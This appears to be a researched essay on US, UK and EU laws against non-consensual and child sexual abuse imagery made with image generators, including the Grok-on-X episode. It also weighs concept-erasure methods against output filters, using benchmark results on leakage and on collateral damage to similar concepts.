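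The main US federal law on sexual images of real people is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). It criminalizes publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including what it calls digital forgeries. A forgery counts only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic picture, so the Act does not cover an obvious fake, however humiliating.

For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that:

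- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the picture is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended harm or caused it.

The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the image shows a minor. In cases involving minors, prosecutors must prove an intent to humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse someone. The provisions on minors cover nude pictures that fall short of child pornography, which the US Congress left to older statutes with harsher penalties.

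The offence is publishing the image, so someone who generates a fake nude of a colleague and shows it to nobody does not commit it. Agreeing to the creation of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication. Both rules depend on what happens after the image is generated.

The Act's second part requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, or someone acting for them, and to make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The FTC (2026) began enforcement on 19 May 2026, the deadline for platforms to have a request process, and it accepts complaints about platforms without one. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a platform that fails to comply faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation.

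The duty falls mainly on services that host what users post. It would cover X, but probably not an image generator that only returns a picture to the person who asked for it. The Act does not require developers to make their models unable to produce such pictures.

### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could have it alter photographs of real people with a short instruction. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes a deluge of realistic images in which women and children had been digitally undressed.

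Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that users made and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this figure from a sample. Some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material, but even a small fraction of 23,000 would be a disaster.

Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X in early January. Dissatisfied with the response, it opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026. The investigation concerns X's duties as a platform, including whether it properly assessed the risk of illegal content before making significant changes to its service (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

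X then announced that Grok would stop undressing real people in images in places where this is illegal, as IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported. A hosted service can apply a rule that depends on the user's location, whereas an edit to the model's weights changes the model for everyone.

Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened its own investigation. The European Commission also investigated X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

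In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated pictures were still on the Grok platform after the announcement. In October, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation. Regulators had strong powers over X throughout, so Vergnolle reasonably asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of the ones it has.

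### British and European laws against the tools

Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, according to Richard Nelson LLP's *Sharing images without consent*. Unlike the American Act, this covers people who never show the image to anyone. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) sets out the government's plan to make both creating and requesting such images priority offences under the Online Safety Act, which would give platforms stronger duties to prevent them.

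As a next step, UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which is broad enough to include a model's weights. The court asks whether a reasonable person would think the defendant supplied the thing for that use. The supplier of an app advertised as a way to undress classmates would plainly be liable, while the supplier of a general image generator probably would not.

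A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. The offence took effect on 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years. On the same day, platforms became subject to a 48-hour removal duty like the American one, but which also covers copies a platform identifies as substantially the same. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to put measures against intimate images and deepfakes in place.

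The UK Parliament was stricter about tools for making child sexual abuse images. Possessing such a tool will be a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and a developer can't use having taken reasonable steps as a defence. In England and Wales, the offence covers tools for making some drawn images as well as realistic ones. It had not come into force by late August 2026.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban, and the member states' governments and the European Parliament added it in March 2026.

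A provider breaks the rule if it intends the system to make these pictures. It also breaks the rule if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union's examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails and output filters. Since these include both removing training data and suppressing outputs, a provider does not have to use concept erasure in particular. The ban also applies to deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use an AI system professionally, if they use it to make these pictures. It does not cover people who use a system only for personal purposes, so only other laws can punish them. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, explains that national law may still allow defences for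 medical or scientific work with child sexual abuse material.

The words "significant technical modification" could matter a great deal for open-weight models. Anyone could switch off the filter that came with Stable Diffusion, so it would probably not be adequate on its own. An edit to the weights is harder to undo, but Suriyakumar and colleagues found that ordinary further training could bring erased concepts back. It is unsettled whether such training counts as a significant technical modification. The Union says that corrective measures should take account of how a provider released its system, including open-source release.

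British and EU rules also differ on what counts as intimate. British law can treat someone shown only in underwear as being in an intimate state, while the EU ban excludes partial nudity that leaves the intimate parts covered. Creating a fake picture of a colleague in underwear could therefore be a crime in England without making the tool unlawful in the EU.

### How these duties differ from copyright's

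When Midjourney produces an image of Darth Vader, Disney can decide whether to sue, negotiate a licence or ignore it. Copyright law also includes criminal offences, mostly aimed at deliberate commercial piracy, but disputes about image generators have been civil cases over money and court orders. Offences involving sexual images can lead to prison for the person who typed the prompt and, in Britain, for the person who supplied the tool. A prosecutor can bring the case even if nobody depicted complains.

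Disney also knows what its character looks like and can pay people to search for it. Someone whose former partner has made a fake nude of them may never find out, particularly if the picture circulates in a private chat. Both 48-hour removal duties start with a report from the person shown or someone acting for them, so they don't help a victim who doesn't know the picture exists. This is a strong reason to prevent the generator from making such pictures, and it hardly applies to cartoon characters.

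An illustrator can license the use of their paintings, and an adult can agree to a sexual picture of themselves, but a child cannot validly agree to one. Sexual images of real children also have no equivalent of fair use. A parody defence might protect a user who ridicules Darth Vader, but not one who makes a sexual picture of a real child, even if it is meant as a joke or as art. Obscenity law does leave room for works of serious value, and the Take It Down Act has exceptions for medical, legal and scientific purposes, but these are much narrower than fair use.

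### Why a 1% failure rate means different things

As a hypothetical example, if users made one million attempts to get a forbidden picture from an edited model and the edit failed 1% of the time, the model would produce 10,000 of those pictures.

If the 10,000 remaining images imitate the illustrator of foggy harbours, the edit has succeeded. The number of lost commissions depends on how many imitations there are and how easily clients can get them, so removing 99% of the imitations should prevent most of the harm. Each remaining image is probably lawful anyway.

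If an edit to an image generator blocks 990,000 of a million attempts to make child sexual abuse material, the other 10,000 still produce images that could each be a crime. Some may show a real child's face, and anyone who has a copy can pass it on indefinitely. The blocked attempts do not reduce the harm to that child.

A determined user can also keep trying. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

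$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A client who wants a cheap book cover may well give up and hire someone, but a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate has less reason to stop, since one image is enough.

Proving that an edit is good enough is also difficult. If a test of $n$ independent attempts produces no failures, the true failure rate is below $3/n$ with about 95% confidence. The HUB benchmark used about 10,000 prompts for each concept. Even if none of them produced a failure, the true rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 in a million. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million attempts without a failure. Erasure methods are far from that rate, since the best one in HUB left NSFW content in 27.2% of images.

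Anyone can check whether an edit has removed Mickey Mouse by trying to generate him, but a developer may not be able to run the same test for abuse material, because trying to generate it can itself be a crime. The EU rules leave room for this testing where national law gives testers a defence. Other developers have to test on something lawful, such as adult nudity, without knowing how well the results carry over to abuse material.

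A second safeguard helps if it catches pictures that the first one misses. If an output filter also misses 1% of forbidden images, and its misses are independent of the edit's, 100 pictures get through instead of 10,000. But both safeguards could miss the same unusual picture, so the real figure is likely to be higher.

The legal standards of "all reasonable steps" in Britain and "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in the EU both allow for some failures. But the EU standard also requires providers to correct misuse that they observe or that people report, so a company that measured a 1% failure rate for abuse material and carried on without correcting it would be in a weak legal position.

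### The case for leaving adult nudity alone

Erasing nudity altogether in response to numbers like these would remove a large amount of lawful expression, including artistic and medical pictures, to reach a smaller amount of unlawful material. The Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Ashcroft* when Congress tried it, writing that the government "may not suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech". The ruling does not bind companies, but if every large provider blocks adult nudity, artists who work with the nude will have few generators left to use.

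The EU's ban excludes nude pictures that depict no identifiable person, non-realistic artistic nudes, and pictures made with the depicted person's explicit consent. A provider that erases all nudity therefore goes well beyond what the ban requires.

Removal duties can also be too broad. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's incentives support at least part of this criticism, because a platform that ignores a valid request risks a penalty, while one that wrongly removes a lawful picture in good faith is immune. American copyright law lets an uploader contest a removal and penalises knowingly false notices, but the Take It Down Act provides for neither. A false report could therefore get an adult performer's lawful work removed. A slower procedure would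 leave victims exposed while copies spread, so a quick way to restore pictures after removal is probably the better fix.

The objection has little force against apps built to undress people in photographs, because hardly anyone needs one for a lawful purpose, but it is much stronger against a general image generator. A provider could refuse sexual edits to photographs of real people unless it has proof of consent, and still let adults generate nudes of invented adults. That would protect the colleague and the classmate in the examples above without treating all nudity as an offence. It would do less to prevent child sexual abuse material, because a model that can draw naked adults and clothed children may be able to combine the two.

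## The view that erasing concepts from the model is the wrong frame

Image generators combine things they have learned separately, so a model may still be able to produce illegal pictures even if every such picture is removed from its training data. Bogen and colleagues think this makes concept erasure a poor way to describe the problem. A model that generalises well enough to be useful can also produce things that were never in its training data, or that someone editing the model believed they had removed. They warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X".

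Bogen and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. It has more than 30 authors from computer science, law and policy. One of them, David Bau, also helped develop ESD and UCE, so the criticism comes partly from inside the field. Several others worked for Google or Microsoft, which would benefit if courts accepted reasonable efforts instead of perfect results, as the paper recommends. Those affiliations are relevant, but they don't determine whether the argument is sound.

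### From deleting records to suppressing pictures

The paper is about "machine unlearning", which includes concept erasure. Interest in unlearning grew out of a privacy problem. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, people can demand that a company delete their personal data. Researchers wondered whether the company would also have to remove the data's influence from any model trained on it. Most of the models they had in mind sorted inputs into fixed categories, such as cats and dogs. Unlearning one person's photographs might change some of a model's answers, but not the list of possible answers.

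An image generator has no such list. Researchers started to use "unlearning" for attempts to prevent particular outputs as well. By early December 2024, Bogen and colleagues had counted 428 papers on unlearning from that year, more than from all earlier years combined. The word now covered both removing training data and suppressing outputs, and people began to assume that achieving one would achieve the other.

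### Five mismatches

The paper describes five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do.

Suppressing a model's outputs does not replace removing its training data. If a developer edits an image generator so that it stops imitating an illustrator of foggy harbours, what the model learned from the illustrator's paintings may remain in its weights and affect other pictures. The edit also would not satisfy a law that required the developer to remove the paintings from the training data.

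Removal does not ensure suppression either. A language model can produce a particular phone number that was never in its training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. To be safe, a developer could remove much more. For Spiderman, that might mean everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human form. This could well work, but the model would lose a great deal that nobody objected to, and there is no obvious place to stop between the narrow removal and the broad one.

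A model's outputs also depend on information that users supply, not just on the model itself. In the paper's example, a model is retrained without one person's records. A user then types in some facts about that person, and the model combines them with patterns from similar people to infer something about the person's health. Users of image generators can often upload photographs. Even if a developer removed every picture of a particular woman from the training data, someone could still upload one and ask for a sexual version.

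Controlling a model's outputs does not control how people use them. A realistic picture of a flooded street could illustrate a school lesson or a false news report, and to prevent misuse the developer would have to foresee an unlimited number of uses.

Unlearning also has side effects, which developers cannot reliably predict. To stop a generator from drawing anything too close to Mickey Mouse, a developer might also have to suppress cartoon mice that Disney has no claim to.

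Erasure researchers accept some of this. *eval-unlearn* (2026), a benchmark for erasure methods, describes retraining on curated data as expensive, and often ineffective because models can combine what is left in the data. It treats suppressing the concept in a trained model as the practical alternative. Bogen and colleagues would probably agree that suppression is more practical, but they deny that it achieves the same thing as removal.

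They also agree with the one-method view on one point. They put "Spiderman" and artistic styles such as Cubism in the same technical category, which they call higher-order concepts. Neither is a single item a developer could delete from a dataset.

### How a model without Disney's drawings draws Mickey Mouse

The best evidence for the gap between removal and suppression is CommonCanvas, a family of image generators. Its developers, who included A. Feder Cooper, the unlearning paper's project lead, trained the models only on images with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse under certain conditions. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), they collected about 70 million images and used software to write the missing captions. This was less than 3% the size of LAION, but people judged the largest model about as good as Stable Diffusion 2.

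Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", CommonCanvas produced a figure that Bogen and colleagues think a court could find substantially similar to Disney's character. The developers had not included unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings in the training data. But people photograph Mickey Mouse at Disney World and share the pictures under Creative Commons licences, which cover the photograph but not the character.

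Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, repeated the experiment with more characters and got recognisable pictures of SpongeBob, Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man. SpongeBob had his yellow skin, two front teeth, white shirt and tie. This handful of selected pictures shows that the model can draw the characters, but not that it does so often. All were made with guidance strengths between 10 and 20, well above the 7.5 used in the ESD tests.

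Researchers usually treat retraining without the unwanted data as the "gold standard" of unlearning. CommonCanvas comes close to that standard for Mickey Mouse, but Disney could still complain about the result. To go further, a developer would have to find and remove every holiday photograph with Mickey in it.

The outcome can be different when a character really is absent from the training data. Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon, first appeared in November 2022, after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used it as a harmless test case in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image Models*. They could not get the model to draw Sprigatito, even with 20 different descriptions, until they trained it further on pictures of the character. Complete removal from the data can therefore work against prompts,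 but a studio can hardly expect that for a character people have been photographing for decades.

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to the illustrator's case. They trained a generator on about nine million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and most other art, and used a text encoder trained only on text. A manual check found that about 0.7% of the remaining images still contained some art, often sculptures. They then trained a small add-on for each of 17 artists, using nine to 50 paintings per artist. When people compared the results with pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had made from the artist's name, 76.2% preferred the new model's version of the style.

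Unlike CommonCanvas with Mickey Mouse, this model needed examples of the artist's work. A developer could therefore leave out an illustrator's paintings, as the illustrator wished, and a user with a couple of dozen of them could still add the style. Ren and colleagues present their result as a way to build generators that artists can choose to join, but they admit that restricting training data may not protect a style.

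Retraining also does little to prove who copied whom. Suppose the illustrator sues, and the company retrains its model without their paintings. If the new model still produces very similar harbours, the company could argue that the paintings made no difference. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect", because copies or imitations of the paintings may still be in the data. If the new harbours look different, the illustrator's argument is stronger but still not conclusive, because two training runs on the same data can also produce noticeably different pictures.

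### Similarity, parody and the filter's own training data

A program that automatically suppresses infringing pictures needs a rule for how close is too close, and the test of substantial similarity does not supply one. Copying a colour scheme might matter for one work and not for another. A technique that suppresses copies of one drawing of Mickey Mouse may miss copies of another. A developer who sets a cautious threshold will block some pictures that a court would allow.

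Parody is even harder to handle. A picture of Mickey Mouse counting money could mock Disney's business practices or decorate a T-shirt that competes with Disney's own. Because the picture may be identical in both cases, neither a weight edit nor a filter can distinguish them. Asking users to state their purpose would not solve this, since anyone can claim to be making a parody. Courts find these cases difficult even when they have all the facts.

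A filter can recognise Mickey Mouse only if somebody trains it on pictures of him or gives it some for comparison. A developer who removed every trace of him from the generator's training data would therefore still have to keep pictures of him for the filter. Bogen and colleagues conclude that removing a character from the whole system may be infeasible, even if removing it from the model is possible.

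Disney would presumably be happy to supply the pictures, but the same requirement is much more unpleasant for someone trying to stop the spread of their own intimate images. Facebook once asked people in that position to upload the images to a special tool so it could find and remove copies.

### Making promises about outputs

Alkhatib and colleagues take the argument a step further. They think developers should stop trying to match an imaginary retrained model and instead offer statistical guarantees about what their systems produce. Let $a = 1$ if a grader, human or automatic, decides that a picture shows what the prompt asked for, and $a = 0$ if it does not. The developer then promises that

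$$P_r(a = 1) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad P_f(a = 0) \ge \beta$$

Here $P_r$ is the probability over prompts the model should still handle, and $P_f$ is the probability over prompts for the thing it should forget. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.99$, at least 95% of ordinary requests must succeed and at least 99% of requests for Mickey Mouse must fail. The promise sets no conditions on weights or training data, so the developer can keep it by editing the model, adding a filter or both.

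This is clearer than claiming that a concept is "erased", and an outsider could check it. But it depends on the grader. If the aim is to prevent infringement, the grader has to judge substantial similarity, which nobody can reduce to a formula. Alkhatib and colleagues reply that an explicit grader at least makes clear which harm is meant to be prevented. That seems right, because Disney and its critics could then argue about the grader's decisions one by one.

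The guarantee also applies only to prompts that resemble the sample the developer tested, and someone looking for a gap will deliberately write different ones. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point to statistical methods for handling shifts in prompts. Those methods may help when users' requests change gradually, but it is harder to see how they would guard against a determined attacker.

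The largest objection is that some people care about the training itself. Alkhatib and colleagues prefer a model that trained on your data but is guaranteed not to reveal private facts about you over one that never trained on your data but might reveal them. An illustrator who objects to the unlicensed copying of their paintings would not share that preference, and privacy law may not accept the guarantee either.

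### What each complaint would require

Asking whether a complaint is about training or outputs separates the cases again, though not neatly into styles, characters and nudity.

Illegal images should be removed from the training data whatever the model produces, but removing them may not be enough to prevent the model from generating new ones. Creţu and colleagues tested a much broader measure, filtering out pictures of children in general. They found that it gave limited protection when a company kept the model on its own servers and none when users could download the weights. It also affected harmless pictures of related subjects.

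A provider's own rule against adult nudity is much easier to satisfy. If the training images were lawful, nobody is entitled to have nudity removed from the weights. The provider can run a classifier on finished pictures and withhold the ones it flags. It can also relax the rule later without changing the model. Mistakes will annoy some users, but a nude image that the classifier misses wrongs nobody if it shows an invented adult.

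Whether suppressing a style helps the illustrator depends on their complaint. If they object to the use of their paintings in training, it does not help and may hide the evidence of that use. If they are losing commissions, it is more useful, because clients see only the pictures. The studio's complaint about new pictures of Darth Vader also concerns outputs, though the weights would matter too under the Munich court's reasoning.

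At least one court has accepted suppression in a privacy case. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on requests to remove personal information from Google's search results. Bogen and colleagues explain that Google had to hide the results from European versions of its search engine, but the ruling did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data.

Sorting complaints in this way is the most useful part of the view. An engineer asked to "erase" something should first find out whether the person wants data removed, pictures stopped or both. The answer may rule out a weight edit before anyone discusses which layers to change.

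### When users can delete the filter

The best reply to all this is that filters work only while the developer controls the system. The table compares them with weight edits.

| | Filter | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | The prompt or the finished picture | The model that makes every picture |
| Effect on other pictures | Blocks some by mistake and leaves the rest unchanged | Can change pictures the developer never meant to touch |
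| Changing the rule later | The developer updates the filter | The developer edits the model again, but downloaded copies stay as they were |
| After users download the model | Users can delete it | It remains until someone modifies the weights |

On a hosted service, the filter has the advantage in most of these respects. With an open-weight model, the last row matters most.

Bogen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that developers who build products on open-weight models would have to add their own filters. This is reasonable for a company that makes a greeting-card app, but it doesn't stop someone at home who downloaded the model because it had no filter. Such people are the main concern with sexual images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

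That leaves the training data and the weights. The evidence on training data is mixed. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted a lot of hostile retraining, while Creţu and colleagues found that filtering did not protect image generators, possibly because the two filters targeted different kinds of content. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the effects of filtering seem to last when it removes an entire scientific or engineering field, but not when it targets something simpler, such as toxic language. A cartoon cat's appearance is probably closer to the simple end.

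Weight edits have a similar limit, since further training can bring erased concepts back. Casper and colleagues think the realistic aim is to make recovering them burdensome. That is a much weaker goal than erasure, but it is still useful if many would-be abusers have little skill or patience.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company filtered several categories of nudity and pornography, as well as known abuse images, from the training data for its FLUX.2 models, then used further training to suppress certain concepts. An outside firm tested the models with about 3,800 prompts, some with photographs to alter. The suppression training reduced the number of vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the models.

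The tests did not measure how well these safeguards survive deliberate modification, which is the crucial question for a downloaded model. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to be harder to get around than those of other models, but has not shown that they are. The company's licences for its most capable models require users to run filters. Two of the smaller models are released under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence with no such requirement.

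### Steering a model away from a concept or destroying it

How long an edit lasts may depend on what it does to the model. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two possibilities. In avoidance, the edit changes how the prompt guides the picture. The words "Van Gogh" no longer lead to his style, but the model could still produce it if guided there another way. In destruction, the prompt still pushes towards Van Gogh, but the edit has made pictures in his style so unlikely that the model produces something close to it instead.

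Avoidance and destruction are difficult to tell apart from a single picture. A generator draws a coherent image even for a string of random letters, so a landscape in place of a Van Gogh does not show whether the model has lost the style. Lu and colleagues therefore gradually strengthened each edit and looked at what replaced the target. With ESD, the replacements varied widely, as images do when a prompt gives no direction, which suggests avoidance. With gradient ascent, a method that directly trains the model to make the target less likely, the model kept producing the same substitute, which suggests destruction.

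UCE also behaved like an avoidance method in the other tests. Some newer methods did not fit either description well. The experiments covered only ten objects and three artistic styles, so they do not show how edits for cartoon characters or nudity would behave.

Researchers can often recover concepts that an edit appeared to have erased. Destroying a concept generally made recovery harder, but it also did more damage to unrelated concepts. A classifier still recognised unrelated concepts in 75.0% of the images that were supposed to show them after UCE, compared with 52.2% after gradient ascent.

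A company that hosts its own model can use a light edit and rely on a filter to catch what gets through. A developer who plans to publish the weights can't rely on a filter, so a heavier edit is more tempting despite the damage it does. Bogen and colleagues are right that an edit to an open-weight model should not count as removal, but that does not mean developers should skip the edit. They also have to get it right before release, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

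## How much legitimate use each erasure destroys

An edit strong enough to destroy a concept usually causes collateral loss, meaning damage to outputs that nobody meant to remove. If a company erases one painter's style, for example, an art student may find that the generator can no longer imitate the work of that painter's friends.

Erasing a concept also prevents lawful uses of it, such as a parody of Mickey Mouse or a nude in an anatomy lesson. Better methods can reduce the damage to other concepts, but they can't preserve these uses, which require the model to generate the erased concept.

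### Why an edit moves neighbouring concepts

Erasing one concept damages others largely because they are entangled, meaning that they share internal features, so changing one changes the others. An invented example with two dimensions shows how this works.

We can represent each concept as an arrow of length 1. Monet is $t = (1, 0)$ and Pissarro, a fellow Impressionist, is $p = (0.9, 0.436)$. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 0.9 here. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means the concepts have nothing in common.

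Suppose an editor wants to shift the model's output for Monet by an amount $d$ while changing the weight matrix as little as possible. The smallest change that does this, and its effect on Pissarro, are

$$\Delta W = d\,t^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W\,p = d\,(t^{\top}p) = 0.9\,d$$

Pissarro therefore moves by 90% of the edit. A concept at a cosine of 0.2, perhaps a garbage truck, moves by 20%.

The editor could require that Pissarro's output not change at all. The smallest change that applies the full edit to Monet and none to Pissarro is $d\,x^{\top}$ with $x = (1, -2.065)$, which gives 1 for Monet and $0.9 - 2.065 \times 0.436 = 0$ for Pissarro. Suppose that Sisley, another Impressionist, is at the same angle on Monet's other side, at $(0.9, -0.436)$, and that the editor forgot to list him. His output now moves by $0.9 + 2.065 \times 0.436 = 1.8$ times the edit, so protecting Pissarro has raised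 the damage to Sisley from 90% to 180%.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which makes this easier to avoid. If Sisley differed from Monet in a direction unrelated to Pissarro's, protecting Pissarro would leave Sisley's shift at 90%. If Sisley and Pissarro were alike, protecting Pissarro would protect Sisley too. The 180% shift is a bad case, but an editor who lists only a few neighbours to protect can't rule it out.

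Listing a concept may not be enough to protect it either, because UCE minimises only the total error. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues prove in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* that a listed concept can still move by at least a fixed share of the target's movement, and that this share grows with the overlap between them. With UCE's extra preservation terms at full weight in the example, Monet moves by only 37% of the intended shift, and Pissarro, who is on the list, moves by 28% of it. Without Pissarro on the list, the figures would be 50% and 45%, so listing him protects him partly by weakening the erasure of Monet.

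### How many similar artists and animals survive

According to *Beyond Text Prompts*, most benchmarks show little about whether similar but distinct concepts survive an erasure. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench to test this. The benchmark pairs each of 15 artists with two whose styles are similar, such as Pissarro and Sisley for Monet, and each of ten animals with four that look similar, such as the tiger and the lynx for the cat.

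The team erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then generated new pictures. The table gives the share of pictures in which CLIP, a network that matches images with words, recognised the concept in the prompt.

| Method | Erased artist | Similar artists | Erased animal | Similar animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.3% | 69.0% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 21.1% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 82.7% |
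| MACE | 20.2% | 49.2% | 15.6% | 66.4% |
| ESD | 15.1% | 40.3% | 24.5% | 65.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5% | 27.4% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.7% | 22.8% | 8.1% | 65.4% |

With all five methods, erasing an artist did more damage to similar artists' styles than erasing an animal did to pictures of similar animals. For artists, the damage also rises steadily with the strength of the erasure. Receler, which removed the most in the HUB benchmark, left similar artists' styles recognisable in only a third as many pictures as before. UCE appears to do little damage, but it also left the erased animal in 41.8% of pictures.

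Erasing "cat" with Receler damaged closely related concepts but not distant ones. CLIP recognised tigers in 27% of pictures, down from 100%, and lynxes in 12%, down from 94%, but it still recognised houses and hot-air balloons every time. A test that checked only houses and balloons would have missed the damage.

Pictures that still showed the right thing often looked worse. Quality scores for pictures of animals related to the cat fell from about 88 to between 72 and 75, depending on the method, on a scale where 100 means no visible distortion. Eleven people also compared pairs of pictures of concepts that should have survived, and they preferred the quality of the original model's pictures to that of pictures from UCE and AdvUnlearn.

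For artists, this means one request can affect a whole school of painters. When Amara and colleagues erased Degas's style, pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt also changed noticeably. No one owns either painter's style today, so the people who lose out are students, teachers and anyone who likes Cassatt. The loss is more personal among living artists, because an illustrator of foggy harbours who asks a company to erase their style could also erase the styles of several colleagues. Some of those colleagues might welcome this, but others might use the generator to draft pictures in their own style.

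### Styles, objects, logos and safe look-alikes

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) covered more kinds of concept, with 206 targets in five categories. ChatGPT chose the five most similar concepts for each target. For NSFW targets, it chose harmless concepts that look similar, such as "intimacy" for "sexual". The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised these similar concepts.

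| Method | Similar styles | Similar objects | Safe look-alikes of NSFW concepts | Similar logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.7% | 94.5% | 63.1% | 39.2% |
| ESD | 20.0% | 74.6% | 48.0% | 27.1% |
| UCE | 30.2% | 86.0% | 61.9% | 33.3% |
| MACE | 58.1% | 79.4% | 57.0% | 34.7% |
| Ablating Concepts | 27.7% | 94.2% | 58.6% | 46.0% |

ESD again did by far the most damage to styles. UCE and Ablating Concepts also damaged styles more than objects, while MACE did slightly more damage to objects. Ablating Concepts hardly erased any objects, which is why it seems to spare them completely. After erasure, the model still drew the named target in 83.5% of pictures.

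With ESD, the damage to styles went well beyond close neighbours. Scores for randomly chosen styles fell from 67.5% to 31.3%, while those for random objects fell only from 94.4% to 87.8%. This is hard to reconcile with the original ESD tests, in which the version for styles had little effect on most other painters' styles. One explanation is that nearly all famous painters are neighbours to some degree, because they share brushwork, canvas and the word "style" in the prompt.

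The supplement to *EMMA* gives examples of these failures. Most methods that erased Monet's style also left the model unable to produce Pissarro's style. After several methods erased "apple", the model responded to a request for an orange with an orange-coloured picture that lacked the fruit's features.

The logo column comes from a category that Wei and colleagues call "copyright". It consists of 30 brand logos, including those of McDonald's, BMW and Heineken, so it is mainly about trademarks. It contains no cartoon characters, so it doesn't measure how much legitimate use a studio's request would destroy. The original model also drew few of these logos recognisably, which limited how far the score could fall. ESD's drop of 12 points means that the model lost 31% of the similar logos it could draw before. By the same measure, it lost 71% of similar styles, 24% of the safe look-alikes and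 21% of similar objects.

The figures for safe look-alikes average over seven NSFW concepts, including violence and hate, so they do not isolate nudity. Harmless words can also lead to harmful images. Ablating Concepts, for example, produced explicit images when prompted only for "intimacy".

Benchmarks differ on how much damage a given method does. After UCE erased an artist, similar artists scored 61.0% in EraseBench and 30.2% in EMMA. The two tests used different classifiers, and EraseBench replaced the erased artist with an empty prompt while EMMA used "art style". In a third test, by Zhang and colleagues, UCE lowered scores for other styles by an average of only 1.1 percentage points, but the five painters in that test, including Caravaggio and Andy Warhol, are easy to tell apart. That test also reversed the usual order, with ESD lowering scores by 19.5 points for other objects and 8.8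 for other styles. Erasing a style probably does unusually heavy damage to similar styles and much less to very different ones.

### When erasing nudity removes the person

Erasing nudity can also damage a model's ability to generate people, because almost every picture of a naked body is also a picture of a person. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* that after some methods erased nudity, the prompt "a person" often failed to produce a person. Erasing Van Gogh's style had a similar effect on stars.

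Kim and colleagues devised a direct check for this. They ask the edited model for a person, then have CLIP choose the best label for the picture from "person" and 80 unrelated objects. The results had a correlation of 0.905 with human counts.

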